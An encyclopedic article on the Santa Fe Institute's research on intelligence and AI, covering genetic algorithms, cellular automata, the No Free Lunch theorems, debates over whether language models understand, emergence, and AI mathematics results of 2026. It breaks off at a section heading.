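# The Santa Fe Institute on intelligence, machine understanding and AI risk

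## The institute and its early computer models of learning and evolution

The Santa Fe Institute (SFI) is a private, nonprofit research institute in Santa Fe, New Mexico. Its researchers study complex systems, such as economies, cities, immune systems and brains, whose many interacting parts produce collective behaviour that is hard to predict from the parts alone. Eight scientists founded the institute in 1984. Six came from the nearby Los Alamos National Laboratory, including the chemist George Cowan, who led the effort and became the first president. The other two were the physicists David Pines and Murray Gell-Mann. SFI has studied artificial intelligence (AI) since its early years, though never as its main subject. It takes no institutional position on AI, so its researchers' opinions are their own.

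Cowan's motives were partly political. In *Conception to birth*, SFI's own account of its origins, German describes Cowan's frustration on the White House Science Council in the early 1980s, where he found that scientific advice counted for less than politics. Cowan also thought physicists were wrong to treat avoiding the social sciences as a virtue. Another, more practical grievance was that a physicist and a biologist who wanted to work together had to ask either a physics department or a biology department for money. The founders planned a graduate university with no departments. Gell-Mann hoped for an endowment of $300 million, but the entire budget for 1985 was $83,000. The founders also did not agree on what to study. The physicist Stephen Wolfram recalls in *My Part in an Origin Story* that he suggested complex systems at a meeting where Cowan, in effect, asked him what they should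 do.

The university never came about, and SFI became largely a place for researchers to visit. It has a few resident professors, a group of postdoctoral researchers and roughly 100 external professors, who hold their main jobs elsewhere and come for workshops and working groups. Nobody has tenure. Edward Knapp, Ellen Goldberg, Robert Eisenstein, Geoffrey West and Jerry Sabloff followed Cowan as president, and the evolutionary theorist David Krakauer has held the post since 2015. The first substantial money came from the US Department of Energy and the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which each gave $250,000 a year. The bank Citicorp then committed $1 million over four years to an economics programme, because its incoming chief executive wanted to know why the bank's economists had not foreseen its losses in Latin America. Private donors, foundations, government agencies and a network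 of member companies now fund the institute, which had a budget of just over $17 million in 2024.

One professor, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, leads most of the current AI research. Her *Curriculum Vita* lists $499,918 from the NSF to plan an institute on the foundations of intelligence (2020–22), $199,661 to develop tests of abstraction (2021–23) and about $800,000 as her share of a larger AI institute (2025–30). Sandia National Laboratories, a US government engineering laboratory, is giving her $603,881 for 2024–26. The Templeton World Charity Foundation, a private charity, supports a broader project on intelligence in cells, people and machines under the researcher Jacob Foster. The foundation's *Building Diverse Intelligences through Compositionality and Mechanism Design* records an award of $1,749,983 for 2022–25, with SFI as the supporting institution. A second award from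 the foundation, of $1,157,767, runs to 2027 through Indiana University. The SFI trustee Daniel Tierney has also paid for AI work, and Google partly paid for one meeting in 2026. These sums are small by the AI industry's standards, which is probably one reason the work consists of theory, small simulations and tests of other people's models.

### Why students of complex systems took up intelligence

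Pines told German that the founders wanted problems that cut across many fields, "problems like human behavior and cognition". SFI co-sponsored a workshop on evolution, games and learning in 1985 and another on adaptive neural networks in 1986. It also convened small groups on artificial intelligence and on cognition. None of those groups became the lasting research network the founders had in mind.

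Later work shows the scientific reason for the interest more clearly. No single ant directs a colony and no single neuron directs a brain, yet both systems process information in a coordinated way. *Evolving Cellular Automata with Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, Crutchfield and Das, 1996) calls this emergent computation and gives economies and the immune system as further examples. Emergence here means that a system as a whole comes to behave in an organised way, which can be described more simply than by describing its parts. (SFI researchers have since asked whether large language models, the neural networks behind today's chatbots, show emergence.) Mitchell and her co-authors wanted to understand how natural systems compute without a controller and to engineer artificial systems that do the same. Nobody knew how to program such a system by hand, but evolution had evidently produced natural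 ones, so they tried to evolve artificial ones.

### Holland's genetic algorithm

The tool came from John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who became involved with SFI in its first years. His genetic algorithm, which he set out in a 1975 book, searches for good solutions to a problem by improving a population of candidates through selection, recombination and mutation. The programmer first chooses a way to represent any possible solution as a string, usually of 0s and 1s. The computer generates perhaps a hundred strings at random and gives each a fitness, a number for how well that solution does on the problem. Fitter strings get more chances to become parents. In a step called crossover, the program cuts two parents at the same random point and swaps their tails. For example, cutting 11110000 and 00001111 in the middle yields 11111111 and 00000000. The program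 then mutates the new strings by flipping an occasional bit at random, scores them and repeats the process.

Holland had a theory of why this should work well. Short groups of bits that raise fitness, which he called building blocks, spread through the population, and crossover joins blocks from different parents into longer, better ones. Each string also contains a great many possible blocks, so scoring one string amounts to testing them all at once.

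He used the same method in a learning program he called a classifier system. The program holds a set of if-then rules and chooses among those that match the current situation, partly by their strength. A rule that leads to a reward gains strength and passes some of it back to the earlier rules that led to its use. From time to time a genetic algorithm breeds new rules from the strong ones and discards weak ones.

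SFI's economists used such learners in their models. In 1994 W. Brian Arthur, who led the economics programme, imagined 100 people deciding each week whether to go to El Farol, a bar that German places just down the road from the institute's early home in a former convent. They enjoy it only if fewer than 60 turn up. No shared forecast can be right, because if everyone expects a quiet night, everyone goes. But when Arthur gave each simulated customer several rules of thumb and had each follow whichever had recently predicted best, attendance hovered around 60. Arthur, Holland and colleagues later built an artificial stock market whose traders forecast prices with rules that a genetic algorithm kept revising. Changing only the speed of learning could change how the whole market behaved. With slow revision, prices stayed near the value that standard theory predicts, and with faster revision,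 bubbles and crashes appeared.

A more ambitious group wanted to evolve something like life. Christopher Langton named the field of artificial life and organised its first workshop at Los Alamos in 1987. *Computational Foundations of Natural Intelligence* describes the field's aim as explaining life, and ultimately cognition, from the bottom up. In the best-known experiment, the biologist Thomas Ray's Tierra, short programs copied themselves with occasional errors and competed for computer memory. Parasites soon evolved that used other programs' copying instructions. Ray had set no goal and written no fitness function, so adaptation needs neither. However, his runs eventually stopped producing much that was new.

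### Evolving a majority vote

In the 1990s Mitchell, the physicist James Crutchfield and colleagues at SFI applied the genetic algorithm to a problem small enough to analyse completely. It involved a cellular automaton, a grid of cells in which every cell changes state at each step by the same rule, according to the states of its neighbours. Theirs was a single row of 149 cells, joined at the ends into a ring, and each cell held a 0 or a 1. If the row started with more 1s than 0s, every cell had to end as a 1, and otherwise every cell had to end as a 0. An ordinary computer does this by counting, but the automaton had nowhere to keep a count, and each cell's next state depended only on its own state and those of three neighbours on each side.

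Seven cells can form 2⁷ = 128 patterns, so a rule is a table of 128 bits, one for each pattern. There are 2¹²⁸ such tables, far too many to try. The obvious rule, local majority vote, fails every time in tests on random rows. Each cell copies the more common state in its seven-cell neighborhood, so blocks of 1s and blocks of 0s form, meet and stop changing.

The genetic algorithm worked on populations of 100 tables. In each generation it ran every table on 100 new starting rows for up to about 300 steps. A table's fitness was the fraction of rows on which all 149 cells ended in the right state, with no partial credit. The 20 fittest tables survived unchanged, and crossover and mutation among them produced the other 80. Random starting rows nearly always hold about as many 1s as 0s, which makes them the hardest cases, and with such rows the algorithm rarely started to improve. The researchers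 therefore used rows whose share of 1s was spread evenly from none to all. This helped early on, but once the tables were good, the test was too easy to improve them further.

They ran the whole process 300 times. In *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata*, Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das report that 280 runs ended in a shortcut. The rule turned every cell to 0 unless the row contained a solid block of about seven 1s, in which case it spread the block (or did the same with 0s and 1s exchanged). Such a block is more likely in a row with many 1s, so the shortcut scored about 90% in training. Another 11 runs produced rules that gave the same answer nearly every time. Only the remaining nine runs found better rules.

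In *A Genetic Algorithm Discovers Particle-Based Computation in Cellular Automata*, Das, Mitchell and Crutchfield then tested rules on 10,000 random rows, and on rows longer than any the algorithm had used. A rule that always gave the same answer would score 50%.

| Rule | 149 cells | 599 cells | 999 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local majority vote, designed by hand | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Block-spreading shortcut, evolved | 65.2% | 51.5% | 50.3% |
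| Best evolved rule | 76.9% | 72.5% | 71.4% |
| Gács–Kurdyumov–Levin rule, designed by hand | 81.6% | 76.6% | 75.7% |

The shortcut is useless on rows of 999 cells, because a row that long will probably contain a block of seven 1s whether or not 1s are in the majority. It earned its training score because such blocks happened to go with the right answer at the row length used in training. The best evolved rule keeps most of its accuracy on the longer rows. It behaves much like a more accurate hand-designed rule that three mathematicians had invented for a different purpose.

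It does this without counting. The row first settles into solid stretches of 1s and 0s. Reading from left to right, a boundary where 1s change to 0s stays put. A boundary where 0s change to 1s produces a checkerboard of alternating 0s and 1s, which spreads in both directions at one cell per step. Each edge of the checkerboard moves through a solid stretch towards the fixed boundary at the far end, and the edge crossing the shorter stretch arrives first. That collision creates a new boundary, which moves back at three cells per step and fills the checkerboard with the state of the longer stretch.

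If the ring has settled into 60 1s followed by 89 0s, the checkerboard replaces all the 1s after 60 steps. The fast boundary then takes about 60 more steps to catch the checkerboard's other edge, so after about 120 steps the row is all 0s, which is correct. The time at which an edge arrives depends on the length of the stretch it crossed, so the collision compares two lengths. When there are many stretches, the same comparison repeats over larger and larger distances.

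Crutchfield and colleagues tested this explanation with models, which Wim Hordijk helped to build, that left out the cells and kept only the boundaries, their speeds and the results of their collisions. For the best rule in this later account, the model predicted 77.5% accuracy, exactly the measured figure. For five of the rule's ancestors, the predictions were mostly within three percentage points of the measured accuracy, and the worst was 74.7% against a measured 69.1%. These results are good evidence that the boundaries carry out the computation. The same analysis explains the mistakes. Sometimes the row settles into stretches that misrepresent the original majority, and sometimes a stretch gets cut off from others of its kind.

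The project had begun as a test of Langton's idea that automata compute best at the "edge of chaos", between frozen and random behaviour. Langton had proposed that the share of 1s in the rule table would show where the edge lay. The physicist Norman Packard evolved automata for this task and found that they clustered near the predicted shares. Mitchell's group repeated the experiment with a more standard genetic algorithm and found that the good rules had a share of about one half, well away from the predicted edge. They attributed Packard's result to a quirk of his program.

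Other researchers later evolved better rules. One group reached 82.8% with roughly 2,500 times the computation, and another reached 86.3% by letting the test rows evolve along with the automata, though that rule lost accuracy faster on longer rows. *Density classification performance and ergodicity of the Gacs-Kurdyumov-Levin cellular automaton model IV* (2017) gives the record as 86.0% and notes that figures from different test procedures are hard to compare. A proof shows that no single two-state rule of this kind can correctly classify every row of every length.

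### The Royal Road and hill climbing

It was still unclear whether the building blocks of Holland's theory explained the genetic algorithm's successes. Mitchell, Holland and the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest designed a problem, called the Royal Road, on which the algorithm should do well if the theory was right. Each candidate solution is a string of 64 bits, divided into eight blocks of eight. A block of all 1s adds 8 to the string's fitness and an incomplete block adds nothing, so the maximum is 64. According to the theory, crossover should quickly combine completed blocks from different parents.

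The rival was about the simplest search there is. Random-mutation hill climbing keeps one string, flips one random bit, and accepts the change unless fitness falls. Mitchell, Holland and Forrest, in *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, ran both methods 200 times. The genetic algorithm needed 61,334 fitness evaluations on average to find the best string. The hill climber needed 6,179, about a tenth as many. (Two more systematic kinds of hill climbing never found it within 256,000.)

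Part of the trouble was what they called hitchhiking. When one string completes a block, its descendants take over the population, carrying along any 0s elsewhere in that string. The population loses its variety, and with it the independent trials that the theory depends on. The hill climber has no population, so it avoids this problem. Its first block takes about 301 evaluations, and later ones take longer because more flips fall on finished blocks. These add up to a predicted total of 6,549 evaluations, close to what they observed.

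Mitchell and colleagues also analysed a perfect genetic algorithm that recognised and saved each block as soon as it was finished. For N blocks of K bits, it would need on the order of 2ᴷ log N evaluations, against 2ᴷ N log N for the hill climber. On the original problem, the perfect algorithm would need roughly 700. No real program can do this, since it would need the right blocks specified in advance, but a real one can come closer with a larger population and gentler selection. On a revised 128-bit problem with slower selection, the genetic algorithm reached the middle levels faster than the hill climber, though neither method finished within a million evaluations. Holland's mechanism can therefore work, but it needs conditions that the standard algorithm did not supply, even on a problem built to suit it.

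### No Free Lunch

Two other researchers at SFI, David Wolpert and William Macready, asked whether any search method could be better than the rest in general. They proved that none can, on one reading of "in general". Wolpert and Macready, in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Search*, circulated the result from the institute, and the standard version is Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. Let f be a cost function, which assigns one of finitely many costs to each of finitely many candidate solutions. Let a₁ and a₂ be any two search algorithms that never try the same candidate twice, and let d be the list of costs an algorithm has found after m tries. Then

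Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₂)

where the sum runs over every possible cost function. Any sequence of results is equally likely under both algorithms once all problems count equally, and so is any measure of success based on those results.

A small example shows why. With three candidates, each with a cost of 0 or 1, there are eight possible cost functions. If an algorithm tries the first candidate and finds a cost of 1, four functions are still possible. The second candidate has a cost of 0 in two of them and 1 in the other two, and the same is true of the third. However the algorithm picks its next candidate, the costs it has already found don't help it predict the next one.

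The theorem implies that if one algorithm beats another on some set of problems, it must lose by as much over the remaining ones, so a good record on a few test problems cannot by itself show that an algorithm is better in general. Anyone who recommends genetic algorithms or hill climbing should therefore say which problems they have in mind.

Some methods can still be better than others on the problems people actually have. The sum gives every cost function the same weight, and in the overwhelming majority of those functions, similar solutions have unrelated costs. Real problems are seldom like that. For example, a small change to a bridge design usually changes its strength only a little. The result holds on a smaller set of problems exactly when the set is what Streeter defines as closed under permutation, meaning that if it contains a cost function, it also contains every version made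 by shuffling the costs among the candidates. Bridge design problems do not meet this condition, because shuffling the costs among the designs produces a function that no longer describes bridges. The theorem also counts only evaluations of new candidates, not the time an algorithm spends choosing them.

Wolpert and Macready themselves later took the result to show that knowledge of the particular problem is needed. In the same work they found an exception for programs that improve by playing against each other, where some methods do beat others even when averaged over all problems. Wolpert has continued to stress hidden assumptions. According to Finadium's summary of a later paper of his, in *“No Free Lunch” algos*, picking the learning method that did worst on held-out data is as good a policy as picking the one that did best, unless one assumes something about which problems are likely.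 Practically everyone does assume this, with reason, but the reason comes from experience rather than from a theorem.

SFI had already run a more empirical test. In 1991–92 Neil Gershenfeld and Andreas Weigend held a competition through the institute to forecast how real data series would continue, including the light from a chaotic laser, a sleeping patient's heart rate and currency prices. Eric Wan's neural network gave the best laser forecast, and a method that looked up similar stretches of past data came close behind. Both found structure that older linear methods missed. No entry forecast exchange rates clearly better than guessing that tomorrow's price would be the same as today's.

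## Arguments about what intelligence and understanding are

The block-spreading rule in Mitchell's cellular automata scored well without doing what its designers wanted. Since 2018 she and some of her SFI colleagues have argued that modern AI often succeeds in a similar way. Their argument depends on what it means to understand something, which is much harder to define than the automata's task of determining whether a row of cells has more 1s than 0s.

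In 1986 the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota wondered whether AI would ever "crash the barrier of meaning". SFI held a three-day workshop on the question in October 2018. Mitchell describes the barrier in *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) as a supposed difference between people, who understand the situations they encounter, and AI systems, which do not yet have a humanlike grasp of the concepts people try to teach them. She suggests this lack of understanding may be why the systems are often narrow and unreliable.

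A month after the workshop, Mitchell made the argument to a wider audience in *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning* (2018), an op-ed in The New York Times. Mark Zuckerberg had said that Facebook would make AI better than people at vision, hearing, language and "general cognition" within five to ten years. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, expected human-level AI by the mid-2020s. Mitchell was certain that both forecasts would fall short. Her certainty was a mistake, because Legg's date has arrived and whether he was right now depends on what counts as human level. In 2018 she did not expect it to be close. She told Quanta Magazine in *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) that she "never would've dreamed" that training on human language and images could take AI this far.

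Her book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019) makes the case more fully. According to Mindscape's *Melanie Mitchell on Artificial Intelligence and the Challenge of Common Sense*, one thing she found missing from AI was "folk physics", the everyday sense of how objects behave. The book also describes a neural network that learned a shortcut. One of her students trained it to pick out photographs of animals, and it relied partly on blurred backgrounds, which are common in such photographs because photographers focus on the animal.

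### Four fallacies about AI

Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) starts from the self-driving cars that several companies had promised for 2020. AI has gone through such cycles since the 1950s, with bold predictions and heavy investment giving way to disappointment and funding cuts. Mitchell blames four common assumptions. (She had listed five in a talk at SFI that March, which Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021) summarise in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*.)

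People tend to assume that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence, so they see any striking success as a step towards general intelligence. Commentators said this of the chess computer Deep Blue, and later of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The engineer Stuart Dreyfus compared such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Deep Blue's skill was indeed useless outside chess. The argument has become less convincing for GPT-3, because later models of the same general kind converse, write code and prove theorems without a separate design for each task. When Quanta Magazine asked Mitchell whether AI still failed to transfer its abilities to new domains, she said she no longer knew how to talk about transfer in something "trained on everything".

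Mitchell also disputes the assumption that what people find easy will be easy for machines, and argues that the reverse is closer to the truth. Seeing, moving and holding a conversation take us little effort, so we don't notice how complicated they are, while chess and complex mathematics have turned out to be easier for machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec explained this by saying that perception and movement evolved over a billion years and that deliberate reasoning is a thin layer on top. Mitchell's argument now looks clearly wrong about conversation. Moravec's explanation perhaps never fitted conversation well, since language is recent in evolutionary terms and people have left an enormous written record for machines to learn from, whereas there is no comparable record of how to walk through a crowd.

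Mitchell's third target is "wishful mnemonics", a term from the computer scientist Drew McDermott. He complained in 1976 that a programmer who names a routine "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what needed proving, and should call it "G0034" and see whether anyone is still convinced that it understands. Mitchell's examples include a top IBM executive's statement that the company's Watson system could "read" medical texts. Researchers also named tests after the skills they hoped to measure, such as reading comprehension, and when a model beat people on such a test, the press reported that computers read better than humans. McDermott's advice is still good, because naming an ability is no evidence that a program has it. But his argument does not show that the program lacks the ability.

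Most AI research treats intelligence as something that happens in the brain alone. Mitchell cites an estimate that a computer doing 10¹⁵ operations a second could probably match the brain if it had the right software, and objects that the estimate leaves out the body. Research in psychology and neuroscience suggests that even abstract concepts draw on bodily experience, and that human reasoning is closely tied to emotion and a sense of self. She therefore doubts that a machine could be superintelligent while lacking basic common sense. But this evidence all comes from humans and other animals, so it is weak evidence about what any possible intelligence must be like. In an interview, Riley's *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* (2026), Mitchell is agnostic about whether intelligence needs a body, though she thinks having one makes learning more efficient.

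### The mathematics results of 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a large batch of AI proofs. *The Mathocalypse* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, counts 372 major results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, finding even a slightly better approximation than a standard method provides is NP-hard, so computer scientists expect no fast way to do it. The proof came with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had used the company's models to obtain a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the proof takes up 17.4 million lines of Lean.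 *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

The results rule out the idea that language models succeed only through shortcuts. A shortcut works because it gives the right answer in most test cases, whereas Lean accepts only a complete derivation. The results also show that a system without a body can do some of the most abstract work people do. But Mitchell's 2021 paper listed complex mathematics among the things that are easier for machines, so the proofs support it on that point, although she probably did not have research at this level in mind.

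Even before the autumn, Mitchell had called an AI solution to the unit distance problem, a puzzle the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind, creative, because it combined two areas of mathematics in a new way. It reminded her of an early program by Douglas Lenat that combined ideas by the hundred, nearly all of them junk, and left a person to find the few good ones. She wanted to know how many wrong paths the new system had tried. That is worth knowing, but the comparison is weaker for the autumn's proofs, since a computer can now check which of them are correct. (It still takes a person to say which are interesting.)

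Aaronson has little patience left for sceptics. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), he describes people who name something AI can't do and then, once AI has done it, insist that nobody ever doubted it and name something else. Mitchell's claims are at least specific enough to check. Her claim about conversation turned out to be wrong. Testing her claims about a child's common sense and about learning from a few examples requires other evidence, because a machine's proof in number theory doesn't show whether it knows what happens when a cup falls off a table.

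### Do language models understand?

In 2023 Mitchell and David Krakauer published a review in the journal *PNAS* of the debate over whether large language models (LLMs) understand language. The preprint, Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, sets out both sides. Those who think LLMs understand point to the models' fluent answers and their scores on tests of language and reasoning, which had risen steadily as the models grew. Their view is also supported by the theory that a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. If so, a model trained on enough text could learn those relations, and with them much of the meaning.

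Their opponents reply that an LLM can learn the form of language from text, but not the meaning. People know what a tickle is because they have felt one, while an LLM can only connect the word to other words. The phrase "stochastic parrots", which Aaronson uses ironically in his title, comes from this side of the debate. People are also quick to credit a machine with understanding, as many did with Eliza, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

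Test scores can mislead too. Each item in one test gave an argument, for example that a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose the vote for life, and asked which of two statements was consistent with it. An LLM called BERT did almost as well as people. But researchers found that words such as "not" in the statements helped predict the right answer. When they rewrote the items to remove these clues, BERT did no better than chance.

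In a 2022 survey of language researchers, 51% of the 480 who answered agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense", and 49% disagreed. The question was about what is possible in principle, so respondents could agree without thinking that any existing model understood anything.

Mitchell and Krakauer themselves think that human understanding rests on concepts, which they describe as compact mental models of what causes what. Their example is the progress from Ptolemy's many circles to Newton's brief account of the planets in terms of gravity. LLMs seem to work from vast numbers of statistical correlations instead. Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether it would still make sense to call those correlations shortcuts if they came to do everything that concepts do. They suggest that there may be several kinds of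 understanding, suited to different problems, much as species suit different environments. Statistical models would do best on problems that need huge amounts of recorded knowledge, and people would do best where knowledge is scarce but causes are clear.

The proposal is sensible but hard to test. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) points out that the review gives neither a definition of understanding nor a way to evaluate it. Without these, one can attribute any new success by a machine to a different kind of understanding.

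Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave probably the best-known argument on the other side. Suppose a model reads a long detective novel up to the point where the detective is about to name the culprit. To predict the next word well, the model has to work out who did it. Text depends on facts about people and the world, so a good enough predictor must somehow represent those facts. This seems right about a very good predictor, but BERT shows that a model can also score well for worse reasons, so the argument doesn't settle what any particular model has learned.

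Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, goes further and thinks digital systems "may soon be much more intelligent than us", partly because identical copies of a model can study different data and then pool what they learn by combining the changes to their internal connections. People have to explain things to each other, which is far slower. Krakauer and Mitchell's work on emergence shows that they would accept this contrast but draw nearly the opposite conclusion from it.

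### Emergence in language models

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described abilities that small LLMs lack and larger ones suddenly have, and called them emergent. On adding three-digit numbers, for example, a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) got 1% right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, a preprint that a journal published in 2026, argue that such a jump is not enough. (The other Krakauer is the neuroscientist John Krakauer of Johns Hopkins University, an external professor at SFI.)

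The jump may come from the scoring. Suppose a model's chance of getting each digit right rises smoothly from 50% to 70% to 90%. If the errors are independent, its chance of getting a three-digit answer right rises from about 13% to 34% to 73%, which looks much more abrupt. A follow-up study found that some reported jumps became gradual improvements under smoother measures, though others have questioned how general this is.

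Even a real jump in performance need not be emergence. A program may do nothing useful until the programmer adds the last loop and then work perfectly, but nobody would call that emergent. The paper also rejects the comparison with water freezing. Temperature is a single number that contains no information about ice, whereas a larger LLM has more text to learn from, more parameters for training to adjust, or both. The paper calls cases like water "knowledge-out", because simple parts produce complex behaviour, and cases like brains and LLMs "knowledge-in", because the system takes in much of its structure from a complex environment. Emergence is possible in both, but when training has shaped every part of a system, good performance may simply be a direct result of that training.

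They require a simpler description of the system that still predicts what it will do. An engineer can predict how water flows from its pressure and total mass without tracking individual molecules. For an LLM, this means finding a compact structure inside the network and showing that the ability depends on it. The evidence could include an internal reorganisation as the network grows, compressed representations that the network uses, a small set of basic elements from which it builds many others, or success on tasks unlike those in training. An abrupt change can also count if it comes with a new and simpler description.

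Krakauer and colleagues' most promising example is OthelloGPT, a small model that other researchers trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. It formed an internal representation of the board, which it had never seen. Krakauer and colleagues are still cautious, because a later study described the representation as a "bag of heuristics" and because they consider the evidence that it caused the model's predictions weak. Calling that evidence weak seems a little harsh, since the original researchers had altered the internal board and found that the predicted moves changed to match.

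Another small network is a harder case for sceptics. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a network that had learned to add numbers as if on a clock face with 113 hours. It turned the numbers into angles and combined them with trigonometry, using only a handful of frequencies, and this worked for pairs of numbers that were not in its training data. This compact mechanism, built from a few elements, explains the ability and generalises, so it meets most of the conditions Krakauer and colleagues set for emergence. But the network is tiny and has only one task. For a full-sized LLM, Krakauer and colleagues quote Anthropic's researchers on the "massive complexity" behind even simple responses. Neural networks can therefore develop emergent capabilities in this strict sense, but how much of what LLMs do works this way is still an open question.

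### Capability and intelligence

"Large Language Models and Emergence: A Complex Systems Perspective" distinguishes emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A calculator is better at arithmetic than any person, but it cannot use that ability to solve another kind of problem. The paper defines intelligence as the use of compact concepts across many problems with little effort. For example, physicists took the inverse square law from gravity and applied it by analogy to electricity and sound. The paper calls this doing "more with less" and describes LLMs as doing "more with more".

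They support the distinction with an experiment on learning. Monkeys and people can both learn arbitrary pairings of symbols by trial and error, and similar patterns of brain activity form as they learn. People can also learn the pairings in minutes from a spoken explanation. They use this to answer Hinton's point about pooling connections. People teach mathematics with a few figures on a page, they argue, and such a narrow channel forces people to find ideas compact enough to pass through it.

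This definition captures what is impressive about human thought, but it makes efficiency part of intelligence. A machine that solved every problem people can solve, and many more, could still fail to qualify because it used too much electricity. The paper also says that nobody has yet shown an LLM reorganising itself in response to an instruction. LLMs do change their behaviour when instructed, so the claim depends on what happens inside them.

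The 2026 proofs fit the distinction only in part. Häggström (2026) writes in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that the AI's own explanation of the Riemann proof runs to more than 250,000 pages, and that Aaronson expects mathematicians will need years to distil the ideas. That looks like "more with more". Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture, but she could not read the AI's proof of it without AI help. Yet she also found a completely new construction in the proof ("some alien craziness") and thought people had a lot to learn from it. Inventing a new construction that settles an old problem is what one would expect of the gifted mathematician whom Krakauer and colleagues contrast with a collection of calculators.

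SFI held a meeting that same October on what it means to understand a proof. Simon DeDeo, one of the organisers, notes in the institute's *Proofs and reasons* (2026) that three years earlier machines were proving theorems from undergraduate textbooks. The participants wanted to know how people discover and make sense of proofs, and how much of the machines' work people will be able to understand.

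### Tools and groups

If human intelligence depends on compact symbols, then it depends partly on tools. David Krakauer distinguishes two kinds of tools for thinking, which he calls cognitive artifacts. Complementary artifacts, such as the abacus, leave their users more capable. People who practise on an abacus for long enough can calculate without one by picturing it. Competitive artifacts, such as satnav, do the work for the user. When satnav fails, a driver who relied on it may be worse at finding the way than before they started using it. The same tool can be either kind, depending on how it is used. This is surely true of an LLM, which can explain a proof to a student or just give the answer.

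Mitchell told Riley that the generality of human intelligence comes more from our "social embedding" than from individual minds. In August and September 2021, SFI held a workshop on collective intelligence, the intelligent behaviour that can arise from interactions among people, animals or machines. SFI professor Jessica Flack and external professor Scott Page were among the founding editors of the journal *Collective Intelligence*, which began publishing in 2022.

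Flack and her colleagues worked out one such mechanism in a captive group of pigtailed macaques. When two monkeys have fought often enough, the one that usually loses starts to bare its teeth silently at the other in peaceful moments, to signal that it accepts the lower position. When a monkey receives this signal often and from nearly everyone, the group in effect agrees that it is powerful, although no monkey tallies the signals. A few males become far more powerful than the rest and can break up other monkeys' fights at little risk to themselves. When the researchers temporarily removed three of these males, fighting increased and the remaining monkeys played and groomed with fewer partners. As in the cellular automata, local interactions together produce information about the whole group, and here the group's stability depends on that information.

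### Two projects on intelligence and the meaning of AGI

The collective intelligence workshop was part of Foundations of Intelligence, a project that Mitchell led with the computer scientist Melanie Moses. The Santa Fe Institute lists six workshops in 2021 and 2022, on subjects from evolutionary computation to the role of the body. They produced reports on the talks and open questions, but no joint theory of intelligence. The project's premise was that AI would advance faster if researchers better understood natural intelligence. AI researchers have since made very fast progress without that better understanding, mostly by training larger models on more data.

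A second project, The Nature of Intelligence, is a series of six meetings led by Mitchell and John Krakauer. At the first, in August 2024, participants debated how language differs from thought, competence from comprehension, and the use of an internal model of the world from automatic behaviour. Mitchell says in the institute's *Investigating the nature of intelligence* (2024) that the meeting brought out many areas of disagreement.

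The third meeting, from 31 March to 2 April 2026, was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. AGI has no agreed definition, so people may never agree on whether it has arrived. As the institute reports in *Looking at AGI through the lens of natural intelligence* (2026), Mitchell thinks AI companies treat intelligence as a collection of small tasks, which leaves out much of what cognitive scientists study, such as learning from other people and acting in the physical world. John Krakauer added that art and science are hard to reduce to tasks because they are open-ended and driven by curiosity.

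The autumn's mathematics supports part of his point but makes the rest less reassuring. Proving the Riemann hypothesis was a well-defined task because Bernhard Riemann had stated it in 1859, whereas choosing what to conjecture is not well defined. But much of science consists of well-defined tasks, and a system that met a definition of AGI covering only those would still be very powerful. After three days' work, the participants agreed on the modest point that many discussions of AGI rely on a conception of intelligence that people who study natural intelligence do not necessarily focus on. Mitchell said they disagreed on some other points, which the institute did not specify. The group plans to write a position paper.

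## Experiments on abstraction and analogy in AI models

If abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to? Most people answer ijl, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, although ijd also fits. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter invented these letter-string puzzles to study analogy in a setting that needs almost no outside knowledge. Researchers now use them to test whether LLMs have abstract concepts, which are general ideas drawn from particular cases that can be used in new ones.

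In the 1980s, long before LLMs existed, Mitchell wrote a program called Copycat to solve these puzzles as Hofstadter's doctoral student. Copycat gradually builds a description of the strings by running many small procedures in a partly random order. One might propose that a letter is the successor of another, and another that two letters play the same role in different strings. A network of concepts influences which proposals the program tries, and related concepts can stand in for each other. This substitution helps with a puzzle like xyz, where z has no successor. Copycat sometimes treats xyz as a mirror image of abc, so that "last" becomes "first" and "successor" becomes "predecessor", and answers wyz. But Mitchell and Hofstadter had supplied every concept by hand, and the program could only solve these puzzles. Researchers don't supply an LLM's concepts this way, so they have to find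 out whether training has produced any.

### Letter strings in altered alphabets

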